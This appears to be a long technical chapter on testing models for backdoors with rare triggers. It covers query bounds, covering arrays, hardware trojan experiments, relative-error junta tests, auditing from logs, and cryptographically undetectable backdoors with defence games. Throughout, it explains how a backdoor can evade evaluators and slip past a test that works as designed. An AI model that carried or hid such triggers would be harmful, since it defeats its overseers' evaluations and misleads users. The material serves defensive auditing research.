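All the tests so far measure a model's distance from a property as the fraction of inputs on which its output would have to change to satisfy it. A backdoor with a rare trigger changes the output on hardly any inputs, so a test can work as designed and still accept the model. Finding the trigger is then a search problem, and the number of queries needed depends mainly on how many possible triggers each query can check.

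### A valid test can accept a backdoored model

A 10-junta with an added trigger of five or more bits is still within 0.05 of a 10-junta, so a test at that distance may accept it. With a twenty-bit trigger, the model's distance from a 10-junta is at most the trigger probability p, about one in a million. A tolerant test that allows that much distance has to accept the model.

A junta test is also unlikely to find the trigger by luck. If the attacker picks the twenty values at random, each query contains the pattern with probability p, however the tester chooses the query. The chance that at least one of q queries contains the pattern is then at most qp, which is less than 0.08% for the 790 queries of the direct junta test.

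If the tester set ε below p, the test would have to reject the model. But every test needs on the order of 1/ε queries, so a test sensitive enough to detect a twenty-bit trigger needs about a million.

### How many random inputs does it take to hit the trigger?

The calculation is the same as for the paired test, with the trigger probability p in place of the influence. The probability that q independent inputs all miss the trigger is (1-p)^q, so ln(1/δ)/p queries are enough to keep the chance of a miss at or below δ. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p queries, or about 95 for a five-bit trigger, 3,067 for a ten-bit trigger and 3.1 million for a twenty-bit trigger. Each extra bit doubles the number of queries, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half.

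At 100 queries per second, 3.1 million queries take just under nine hours. Finding a forty-bit trigger, the length of five text characters, would take about a thousand years.

Knowing which inputs the trigger uses helps only if the tester avoids repeating patterns. For a ten-bit trigger in known positions, trying each of the 1,024 settings once is certain to include the trigger. When the values were drawn at random instead, the paired test described earlier needed 1,534 pairs, or 3,068 queries, to detect such a trigger, almost exactly as many as when sampling whole inputs.

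A tester may also hit the trigger without noticing it. Suppose a classifier makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of inputs. In 3.1 million queries, it will make about 31,000 of them, while on average only three inputs will contain the twenty-bit trigger. Unless the triggered output is recognisably different, for example because the controller issues a forbidden command, the tester has to pick out those three errors from the ordinary ones.

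### What can an evaluator conclude about deployment?

Srivastava studies how accurately an evaluator can estimate the harm a model will do after release. In the setup described earlier, the trigger has probability p during evaluation and a larger probability d in deployment. The unsafe model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by L when the trigger is present. A safe model behaves the same as the unsafe one on every input without the trigger, so their average losses in deployment differ by dL.

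For an evaluator who only samples q inputs, Srivastava proves that the average error is at least (dL/4)(1-p)^q for one of the two models. The idea is simple. With probability (1-p)^q, none of the samples contains the trigger. The evaluator has then seen the same outputs from both models and has to give the same estimate for both. Since the true values are dL apart, that estimate must be wrong by at least dL/2 for one of them. (The published bound has a 4 instead of a 2 because the proof uses a general lemma that loses a factor of two.)

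For example, suppose an attacker puts a twenty-bit trigger into half of all inputs in deployment, and the trigger always raises a backdoored model's loss from 0 to 1. The true loss in deployment is then 0.5 for the backdoored model and 0 for the safe one. After 100,000 samples, the evaluator's average error in estimating this loss is still at least 0.11 for one of the two models.

Choosing queries based on earlier answers does not help the evaluator in Srivastava's construction, because the trigger set has no pattern to learn. A random function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below p form the trigger set. The numbers of any q inputs are independent of one another, so each new query has probability p of being in the set, whatever the evaluator has seen. Independence between pairs of inputs would not be enough, because the choice of each query can depend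 on all the earlier answers together. The chance of finding a trigger in q queries is therefore at most qp, and the average error is at least (pL/4)(1-qp).

This bound is much weaker than the earlier one because it contains p in place of d. Srivastava explains that if every input is equally likely to be in the trigger set, then triggers also make up a fraction p of deployment inputs on average, so the construction doesn't make the trigger common in deployment. With p at one in a million and L = 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most one in four million. An evaluator who assumed the model was safe would be wrong by only about one in a million on average.

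The averaging is valid only if nobody chose the deployment inputs using knowledge of the trigger set. An attacker who knows the set can send only triggered inputs. This raises the difference in loss to L, while an evaluator who doesn't know the set still finds a trigger with probability at most qp. Srivastava instead obtains a large difference by using cryptography to hide the trigger from every efficient evaluator.

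### How many triggers can one query rule out?

A trigger set scattered at random over all inputs is the worst case for a tester. Real triggers usually have some structure, and *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much that structure can help. In its main example, a starting point leads at random to one of M branches. There are M possible policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation, and each takes an unusual action on just one branch. Every action earns the same reward, so a tester can't detect the unusual action from the policy's score.

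Suppose an auditor must identify the right policy among M candidates, and can query any situation to see exactly what the policy would do there. Each query checks one branch, so after q queries the auditor can identify the right policy with probability at most (q+1)/M. More generally, if each query would give an unusual answer for at most b of the M candidates, the auditor needs on the order of M/b queries.

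The same counting works for the running example. There are about 3.6 × 10^47 possible twenty-bit triggers among 1,000 inputs. Every query contains one pattern for each choice of twenty inputs, so it checks about 3.4 × 10^41 triggers at once. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2^20, or about a million, and the total number of inputs cancels out. A 95% chance of finding the trigger therefore takes at least 996,000 queries, even if the tester chooses each one based on earlier results. Random sampling takes 3.1 million, so the best possible strategy could save at most about two-thirds of those queries.

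Shihab and colleagues emphasise that a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make an audit hard. If a policy chooses independently between two actions in each of twenty situations, there are about a million possible policies, but twenty queries, one per situation, identify the right one. Some triggers can also be checked in bulk. If the trigger is a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000 and works anywhere in a prompt, whatever surrounds it, a prompt of 1,000 different words tests 1,000 candidates at once, and fifty such prompts cover the vocabulary.

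Randomness in the outputs makes the search longer. If the auditor sees only one sampled action per query, the number of queries is at least on the order of M/β, where M is the number of candidate triggers. Here β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and triggered outputs, which measures how much evidence each sample provides on average. For a trigger that changes an action's probability from 50% to 55%, β is about 0.005. The proof then implies that an auditor needs at least about 177 samples per candidate to keep the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss from adding up to more than one third. Shihab and colleagues note that the usual method of scanning each candidate in turn takes about log M times as many queries, because more candidates mean more chances of a false alarm.

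### Covering every short pattern

Random sampling has a good chance of hitting one particular trigger. A tester who wants to be certain of hitting every trigger of length m can use a covering array, which is a list of tests in which any m inputs take all 2^m possible settings at least once. For example, in the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each.

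Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, give a short proof that a fairly small list of tests can include every combination of values for every choice of m inputs. Suppose we choose N tests at random for n binary inputs. A given pattern, meaning particular values for m particular inputs, is missing from all of them with probability (1-2^-m)^N. There are C(n,m) × 2^m patterns, where C(n,m) is the number of ways to choose m inputs, so the average number of missing patterns is C(n,m) × 2^m × (1-2^-m)^N. If this average is below 1, some list of N tests must miss none, because the number missing is always a whole number. Solving for N gives about 2^m × ln(C(n,m) × 2^m), which is on the order of m × 2^m × log n.

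The table compares the two methods for 1,000 inputs.

| Trigger length m | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting one trigger | Tests enough to contain every trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 5 | 95 | 1,046 |
| 10 | 3,067 | 62,300 |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 115 million |

The covering array takes more tests, but it tries every m-bit trigger. The number of tests depends very little on the number of inputs. Going from 1,000 inputs to a million would roughly double the numbers in the last column. The factor of 2^m is unavoidable, because any m inputs have 2^m settings and each test tries only one of them.

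The proof does not specify which tests to use. One practical method builds the array one test at a time, choosing each test to cover at least as many new patterns as a random one would on average. This produces many of the smallest known arrays, but the computer must track every uncovered pattern. Even with 54 inputs of three values each, there are 18.8 billion six-input patterns to track, according to Sarkar and Colbourn. They propose a less demanding two-stage method, which adds random tests until few patterns remain uncovered, then adds one test for each of those. For five-bit triggers in 1,000 inputs, their formula gives 969 tests instead of 1,046.

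Much smaller arrays are possible for the shortest patterns. For pairs of binary inputs, an exact formula gives a minimum of 14 tests for 1,000 inputs. For longer patterns, *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) notes that finding the smallest array is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### Covering arrays in practice

Software engineers use these arrays to find bugs that appear only when several settings coincide. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) reports that more than 1,000 organisations, especially in aerospace, use the tools developed for this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Simos describes a test of how software libraries check the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A set of 1,670 certificates, covering every combination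 of five features, revealed six discrepancies between libraries. An earlier method that assembled 500,000 certificates from randomly chosen parts revealed eight.

Hardware security offers a closer parallel to backdoored models. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, 2016) tested a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard, after adding malicious logic. One design checked eight bits of the 128-bit key for the pattern 11100101. When the pattern appeared, a single extra gate made the circuit decrypt instead of encrypt, or the reverse. An attacker could choose among about 366 trillion eight-bit triggers like this one.

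A suite of 17,544 tests covers every eight-bit pattern, and it activated each eight-bit trigger in the experiments at least 43 times. An older method for building such a suite needed about 11 million tests, according to Simos. Shorter suites of 720 tests, designed to cover every six-bit pattern, also activated all the eight-bit triggers, though they aren't guaranteed to.

Voyiatzis and colleagues also compared their suites with the same number of random tests. The two did about equally well on individual triggers, but the random tests left out more of the possible triggers.

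| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Tests | Triggers missing from random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 1,649 |
| 4 | 170,688,000 | 112 | 129,882 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 4,268,479 |

They could not extend the count beyond six bits, but the formula for missing patterns predicts about 4.1 million for the last row, close to the number they found. For eight-bit triggers and 17,544 random tests, it gives far less than one missing pattern, so a random suite of that size would almost certainly cover them all. The formula also shows that some suite of about 8,600 tests covers every eight-bit trigger. The designed suites therefore have a clear advantage for short triggers, but at eight bits the random tests would have done just as well.

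In these experiments, the researchers could compare every output with a trusted software version of AES, so a single activation was enough to expose the malicious logic. Testers of neural networks rarely have a trusted version to compare against. If the model is supposed to be a 10-junta, the tester can build a substitute by finding the ten relevant inputs and recording the output for each of their 1,024 settings, then look for departures from that table.

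A covering array also requires the trigger to be a fixed pattern within one input. Some hardware triggers activate only after a sequence of events or when a counter reaches a set value. *COVERT* (2026) tests for such triggers by activating unusual events inside a processor. Its tests activated about 60% of the triggers built from sequences of these events in the part of the processor that fetches instructions, and nearly all of those in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic. These rates were measured on a particular set of triggers and do not come with a covering array's guarantee.

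### Recovering the trigger from one example

Once the tester has a single input x that activates the backdoor, repeated binary searches can recover a twenty-bit trigger among 1,000 inputs in a little over 200 queries, as mentioned earlier. The full procedure is:

1. Make a copy of x and flip every bit except the trigger bits found so far.
2. Query the copy. If it still activates the backdoor, the bits found so far are the whole trigger, and the search is over.
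3. Otherwise, run a binary search between x and the copy, which ends at a trigger bit that the tester hasn't yet found.
4. Add that bit to the list and return to step 1.

Each binary search takes at most ten queries, so twenty of them take at most 200. Step 2 adds 21 more, for a total of at most 221. Flipping the bits of x one at a time would take 1,000. No method can do much better than 221. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 possible sets of twenty bits, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number remaining, so any method needs at least 138 queries.

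Nearly all the queries needed to find a twenty-bit trigger from scratch are therefore used to get the first activation, which takes up to 3.1 million queries at 95% confidence.

If the model has several triggers, flipping all the other bits might activate a different one. Redrawing those bits at random instead rarely creates another trigger, but it takes more rounds because about half the bits keep their old values. The search recovers only the trigger present in x, so others may remain.

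The tester also needs to track the malicious behaviour itself, because tracking an ordinary change in the output would lead the search to an ordinary input rather than the trigger. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a related method for hardware that locates a trigger using only the patterns in the tests already run and their results.

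### Measuring distance on the scale of the rare behaviour

Not every trigger is a single fixed pattern, so a tester may want to know more generally what a rare behaviour depends on. The usual distance between two functions, the fraction of all inputs on which they differ, doesn't help, because it puts every rare behaviour close to one that never happens. Chen, De and colleagues (2024) proposed a different measure in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*. Let f be 1 on inputs where the model shows the rare behaviour and 0 otherwise. The relative distance from f to another function g is the number of inputs on which they differ, divided by the number of inputs on which f is 1.

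The function that always outputs 0 has an ordinary distance of about one in a million from a twenty-bit trigger, but a relative distance of 1. A function that checks only nineteen of the twenty bits also has a relative distance of 1, because it outputs 1 on two inputs instead of one.

A tester would need a huge number of queries just to find an input on which f is 1, so relative-error testing provides random samples of such inputs in addition to ordinary queries. Chen and colleagues show that a tester without these samples can still use an ordinary test at a much smaller distance, but this multiplies the number of queries by about 1/p.

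The samples greatly reduce the number of queries needed to test juntas. If a k-junta is ever 1, it is 1 on at least a 1/2^k fraction of inputs, so the earlier approach, which used an ordinary test, took on the order of 2^k/ε queries. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) queries and samples. With k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the number falls from about 21 million to about 2,400, ignoring constant factors.

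Their test closely follows Bshouty's junta test for unknown distributions, but each round starts from a sample on which f is 1 and redraws all the inputs outside the blocks found so far. If the test finds at most k relevant blocks, it checks that each block behaves as if it contained only one relevant input, and that changing the other inputs in those blocks does not change f's value.

For the running example, the tester can skip the blocks and search individual inputs. If f is at relative distance 0.05 or more from every 10-junta and the tester has found at most ten relevant inputs, redrawing the other inputs turns f from 1 to 0 with probability at least 0.025. To see why, fix the values of the found inputs and let a be the fraction of settings of the others for which f is 1. The best function of the found inputs is wrong on a fraction min(a, 1-a) of these settings. How often a redraw turns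 f off depends on a(1-a), which is at least half of min(a, 1-a).

Running 680 rounds therefore gives at least a 95% chance of finding eleven relevant inputs, using 680 samples and at most 790 queries, including the binary searches. A twenty-bit trigger fails the test much sooner because almost every redraw destroys it. About eleven samples and 120 queries are enough to show that it uses more than ten bits.

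The tester needs the redrawn inputs. Every sample has f = 1, so the tester could not distinguish f from a function that is always 1 using samples alone. For the same reason, relative-error testing isn't just distribution-free testing with samples from the triggered inputs. A function can agree with f on all those inputs and still be far from f because it also equals 1 on many others.

### Which other kinds of trigger can these tests handle?

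A junta test checks whether a behaviour depends on few inputs, but a trigger may be long and still have a simple form. Testing whether f is a single fixed pattern of any length takes only about 1/ε queries and samples. In the distribution-free setting, the number of queries needed grows as a power of n.

An attacker might also use several patterns, any one of which activates the backdoor. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether f switches on for any of at most s patterns. The number of queries is polynomial in s and 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the length of the patterns. The test first sorts the patterns into clusters. Patterns in the same cluster share a part and differ only in a limited number of other inputs, so the test can examine each cluster separately.

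According to *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026), relative-error testing takes at most polynomially more queries than ordinary testing for monotone functions, juntas, decision lists and several other classes. Triggers that fire when a weighted sum of the n inputs passes a threshold are an exception. Ordinary testing for these triggers takes a number of queries that doesn't depend on n, but relative-error testing takes at least on the order of log n, ignoring smaller factors.

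### When would an auditor have triggered samples?

An auditor may have suitable samples after something has gone wrong. For example, a robot fleet operator could have a log of the sensor readings from just before each unexplained stop. Someone who finds poisoned training data, such as the stickered stop signs in the BadNets experiment, also has examples of the trigger.

In the Volkswagen case, regulators already had inputs that triggered the unusual behaviour, but didn't realise it. The unusual behaviour was the low-emission mode, and the official test cycles were among the few kinds of drive that kept the car in it. Searching the drives between a test cycle and an ordinary road journey could have led regulators to one of the signals the software checked.

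Real samples rarely meet the theory's requirement that every triggered input be equally likely. If all the logged failures come from one attacker on one night, they will share features that have nothing to do with the trigger. Queries can reveal which shared features matter, because changing an irrelevant one doesn't change the behaviour. But the tester may never see other ways of causing the same behaviour. If the trigger is a single known pattern, the tester can make as many better samples as needed by keeping the pattern and choosing the rest of each input at random.

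Before any failure, an auditor usually has no triggered samples at all and has to search for the first one.

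## What can be learned from recorded inputs and outputs alone?

An auditor can't always run the model. After an accident, for example, investigators may have only a log of the sensor readings and the controller's responses. *Testing Juntas Optimally with Samples* (Beretta, Harms and Koch, 2025) gives the example of medical records that show whether each patient has a certain disease. Researchers can collect more records, but they can't make up a patient and see whether that person is ill. A log of a few thousand records can contain enough information to test whether ten inputs determine the output, but the test may take far too much computing.

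### Why the earlier tests don't work on a log

The paired test on ten suspect bits among 1,000 independent fair bits requires two records that agree on the other 990 bits. A given pair of records does so with probability 2^-990, so no log will contain such a pair. Binary search requires hybrids of two inputs, which the log won't contain either. From two records with different outputs, the auditor can conclude that at least one of the roughly 500 bits on which they differ is relevant, but can't tell which.

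Many pairs of records agree on a small set of inputs. A log of 2,200 records contains about 2.4 million pairs, and about 2,400 of these agree on any given set of ten fair bits. If two records agree on all ten inputs but have different outputs, the model's output can't depend on those ten inputs alone, provided that the model is deterministic and the log includes everything it received.

Beretta and colleagues base their test on such conflicts:

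1. For each set of k inputs, group together the records that have the same values for those inputs.
2. Rule out the set if any group contains both outputs.
3. Reject the model if this rules out every set. Otherwise, accept it.

The test never rejects a k-junta, because the inputs that the junta uses can't produce a conflict.

### How many records does the test need?

Beretta and colleagues proved that the test can work with on the order of (1/ε)(√(2^k log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k)) records, whatever distribution the inputs come from, where C(n,k) is the number of possible sets of k inputs. They also proved that for some distributions every test needs at least a constant fraction of that number, even if the test is allowed to sometimes reject a k-junta.

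The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday paradox, where 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. The k inputs have 2^k possible settings, and if all settings are equally likely, about √(2^k) records are enough for two records to share one. The log C(n,k) terms appear because the test has to rule out every wrong set, so its chance of failing on any one set must be tiny. The factor 1/ε appears because conflicts are rarer when the model is closer to a junta.

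The table leaves out constant factors and uses natural logarithms, with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

| Task | Records, k = 10 | Records, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether k inputs are enough | 5,800 | 200,000 |
| Find k such inputs | 5,800 | 200,000 |
| Learn the function as well | 22,000 | 21 million |

The constants in the proof give about 125,000 records for k = 10. For the independent fair bits of the running example, a direct calculation shows that 2,200 are enough. A model at distance 0.05 is hardest to detect if, for a given set of ten inputs, its outputs split evenly in a tenth of the 1,024 settings and never vary in the rest. With 2,200 records, each of the roughly 102 split settings has about a 43% chance of showing both outputs, so the chance that none of them does is about 10^-25. Even after multiplying by the number of possible sets, the auditor has less than a 5% chance of failing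 to rule out every set.

This is only about three times the 790 queries of the direct junta test, but the difference grows quickly with k. Going from 10 inputs to 20 multiplies the number of records in the table by 35 but less than doubles the number of queries the direct junta test needs.

### Enough records, but too many sets

The main obstacle is computing time. A computer checking a billion sets per second would need about eight million years to try all 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten inputs.

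Collecting more records doesn't solve this problem, which gets much worse as the number of inputs grows. If the model had a million inputs instead of 1,000, the formula's record count would rise only from 5,800 to about 9,600, but the number of sets would rise to about 3 × 10^53. An auditor who can make queries doesn't have to search through these sets, because each binary search leads directly to a relevant input.

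### Testing is as hard as finding the inputs

Deciding whether a model's output depends on at most k of its inputs takes as many records as finding those inputs, up to a constant factor. To prove this, Beretta and colleagues chose k inputs at random and then a random function of those inputs that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. If the log is too short, the outputs look like independent coin tosses, so an auditor can't distinguish this function from a random function of all the inputs or work out which k inputs it uses.

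Unlike Blais's test, a test that has only a log must in effect identify individual inputs, so the number of records it needs grows with n, although slowly.

Beretta and colleagues count a set of inputs as correct if some function of them agrees with the model on all but a fraction ε of the distribution, so a correct set may not contain the inputs the model uses. For example, when the controller copies one of three tank sensors, each with a 1% error rate, each of the other two matches its output about 98% of the time. At ε = 0.05, any of the three would be a correct answer. A long enough log would rule out the two wrong sensors. But if two sensors agree in every record, the log can't show which one the controller copies. An auditor who could run the controller could find out by changing just one of them.

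### Tolerant testing takes nearly as many records as learning

A tolerant test can't rule out a set of k inputs because of one conflict, since a model close to a k-junta may produce a few. It has to estimate how evenly the outputs split within each setting of those inputs, which requires several records with the same setting.

Beretta and colleagues proved that for some fixed pairs of distances ε₁ and ε₂, a tolerant test needs nearly 2^k records, even when the inputs are independent fair bits. They built two families of models whose outputs split differently on average. Records from the two families look almost identical until some setting has appeared more than a fixed number of times. An exact test needs only about √(2^k) records when the distance and the number of inputs are fixed. Adding two relevant inputs therefore doubles the number of records for an exact test and nearly quadruples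 it for a tolerant one.

The tolerant estimate described earlier uses 612,000 random queries. It also works on a log of 612,000 independent records, because it does not require the tester to choose inputs. Consecutive sensor readings are usually similar, so an auditor may need a much longer log to get that many independent records.

### When is a faster search possible?

Knowing how the inputs are grouped can make the search easy. If the auditor treats each of the hundred ten-bit sensors as a single input and asks whether the controller uses only one of them, there are only a hundred sets to check. With independent fair bits, about 700 records give a 95% chance of ruling out all hundred if the controller is at distance 0.05 or more from every function of one sensor. A laptop can check all the sets in well under a second.

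Monotone functions are also easier because each relevant input is correlated with the output on its own, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A fire alarm that depends on a particular detector sounds more often when that detector has tripped, so the auditor can compare how often the alarm sounds when each detector has and hasn't tripped. This doesn't work for parity, where no single input helps to predict the output.

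No known algorithm does nearly as well for juntas in general. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, a 2025 paper on learning from correlated inputs, gives the best running times for independent fair bits as about n^(0.7k) and n^(0.6k). In the running example, n^(0.6k) is 10^18 steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors. Servedio notes that with queries, the time is polynomial in n and 2^k.

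### A limit on computing time that lost its support

Beretta and colleagues also cite a limit on computing time. If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can test for k-juntas under an unknown distribution in time n^(k-γ), for any constant γ above 0, even at a distance of 1/3. This hypothesis is a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of short clauses.

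In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ordinary hypothesis, and therefore the strong one, so time bounds based on either are no longer supported. The sample bounds above are unaffected because they depend only on how much information a log contains.

The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026) give the running time for v variables as 2^O(v log log v/√log v). They show that many of the affected bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. But their method doesn't prove the junta bound, because it concerns running times much longer than n^(k-γ), which is polynomial for any fixed k.

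### Evidence from cryptography

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives newer evidence that no fast method exists for juntas in general. The evidence is based on learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem that cryptographers use to build encryption schemes. Someone picks a secret list of d whole numbers and publishes many linear equations in those numbers, each with a small random error in its answer. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number q. The problem is to distinguish these answers from random numbers. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve it.

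Vardi's stronger assumption is that no algorithm can do this in time 2^o(d), meaning that every algorithm takes exponential time. Under that assumption, no algorithm can learn k-juntas on n inputs in polynomial time from random examples if k grows faster than log log n × log log log n. This threshold is low, since log log n (to base 2) rises only from about 3.3 to 4.9 as n goes from a thousand to a billion. When n is large and k is just above the threshold, the hard part is finding the relevant inputs. Once they are known, the junta's table of outputs is easy to fill in because it has far fewer than n entries.

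The proof turns encrypted messages into examples for a learner:

1. Encrypt many random bits with a public key. Each encrypted message is an input, and the bit inside it is the label.
2. Divide the secret key into blocks. For each block, add a table to the input that lists what the block would contribute to decryption for every value it could have.
3. Decryption now needs only one entry from each table, plus one other number. The secret key determines which entries these are, so they are the same in every example and the label is a junta of the expanded input.
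4. A learner that could predict the labels of new examples would be able to read encrypted bits, which would solve LWE.

Suppose the secret key has six digits. Splitting it into blocks of two digits gives three tables of 100 entries, and decryption reads three of the 300 entries. Blocks of three digits give two tables of 1,000 entries, and decryption reads two of the 2,000. Longer blocks make the junta smaller but the input longer. Vardi also rounds the entries, which further reduces the number of relevant bits.

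Testing every set of inputs takes time n^O(k). For k up to the order of log n, and under mild technical conditions, Vardi's stronger assumption rules out time n^o(k/(log k log log n)). Any faster algorithm could therefore reduce the exponent by a factor of at most about log k × log log n.

These results concern how running time grows for large n, and distributions made from encrypted messages. Vardi leaves open whether juntas are also hard to learn when the inputs are independent fair bits, so the running example might still have a fast solution.

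### Does the lattice assumption still stand?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in time m^O(log m), where m measures the size of the lattice's repeating structure. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two variants, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new attack exploits those patterns, which the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored.

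The new algorithm doesn't contradict Vardi's assumption, because that assumption is about unstructured LWE and ordinary computers. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the results. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems with ordinary or quantum computers, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for these systems. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to LWE. Its algorithm needs more quantum states than the known conversion from LWE supplies, so it isn't an attack on standard LWE either.

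The stronger assumption, that LWE takes exponential time, looks more vulnerable than this suggests. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Extending such an attack to unstructured lattices would break the assumption.

Vardi also proves a version that could still hold if LWE can be solved slightly faster than exponential time, because it assumes only that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(d^β), for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1. The threshold for k is then higher. With β = 2/3, for example, juntas are hard to learn once k reaches the order of √(log n) × (log log n)², which is still well below log n for large n.

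## Can a trigger be hidden from every efficient test?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester with only query access can find certain backdoors. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by contrast, two queries are enough to confirm a backdoor once its maker reveals it.

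The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees of junta tests. These tests check for dependence that often affects the output, so they may accept a model with a rare trigger. The methods that recover rare triggers must start from an input that activates the backdoor, and they work best when the trigger is a simple pattern.

Blais's bound is on the number of queries, while the cryptographic theorem limits computing time, so a tester with unlimited time could still try every input. An attacker hardly needs cryptography against a tester who can only make queries, because the rare-trigger bounds already show that finding a long random pattern takes too many queries.

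### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The attacker has to send the trigger to the model to use it, so a defender can inspect inputs as they arrive instead of searching in advance. In the running example, suppose the defender knows which ten inputs should matter, and an attacker has added a twenty-bit trigger. The defender runs the model on the incoming input, redraws the other 990 bits, runs it again and compares the outputs. At least ten trigger bits are among those 990, so the trigger survives the redraw with probability at most 1 in 1,024. If the trigger had changed the output, the output will almost always change back. About one ordinary input in a million causes a false alarm. The check takes two queries, while finding the trigger by random sampling takes about three million.

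This works because the defender knows a lot about the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the general case as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
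4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender has more than black-box access, because it can read the full description of the function as well as run it on random inputs. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The trigger must be random because the attacker could otherwise make the two cases look identical. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could in effect remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by making f output 1 only on x* and f* output 1 only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input.

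When the attacker has to choose f first, this trick fails. The original function almost certainly outputs 0 on the random trigger, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1 and will almost never be wrong.

### How rare must the changes be?

The answer depends on how varied the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of outputs. The VC dimension is 1 for the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, because no such function outputs 1 on two inputs. It is at least 1,024 for 10-juntas, because a 10-junta can give any output for each of the 1,024 settings of its ten input bits.

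Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can succeed with confidence tending to 1 exactly when ε times the VC dimension shrinks to zero as the number of input bits grows (written ε = o(1/VC dimension)).

The defender succeeds by predicting what the original function would have output on the suspicious input:

1. Run the model on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. Even if the model has a backdoor, the chance that this sample includes an altered input is at most about 1/5.
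2. Use the sample to predict the output on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote differs from the model's actual output.

Altered inputs spoil only a minority of the votes, and the rest are reliable if each sample is much larger than the VC dimension. This is why ε must be much smaller than 1/VC dimension.

If ε is too large, the attacker can use a set of inputs on which every combination of outputs is possible. The attacker chooses these outputs at random, then flips the output for the trigger. The new outputs look just as random as the old ones, so the defender can only guess.

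The defender's assumptions about the backdoor can therefore matter as much as its rarity. A defender might assume that the model is a 10-junta with at most one added twenty-bit trigger. Counting the functions that fit this description shows that their VC dimension is at most about 1,260. If the trigger changes one output in a million, the constants in the proof give this defender at least a 98% chance of winning. If the defender instead assumes only that the backdoored model is some 30-junta, the VC dimension is at least a billion, and the attacker can reduce the defender to guessing.

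### Defence with limited computing time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a faster defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

The reverse isn't true in general. In a large collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker has no valid f* to choose. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. The proof assumes that programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without that assumption.

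Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender does barely better than random guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

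Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the input bits are independent and fair, the defender only has to run the tree once and see how deep the leaf is.

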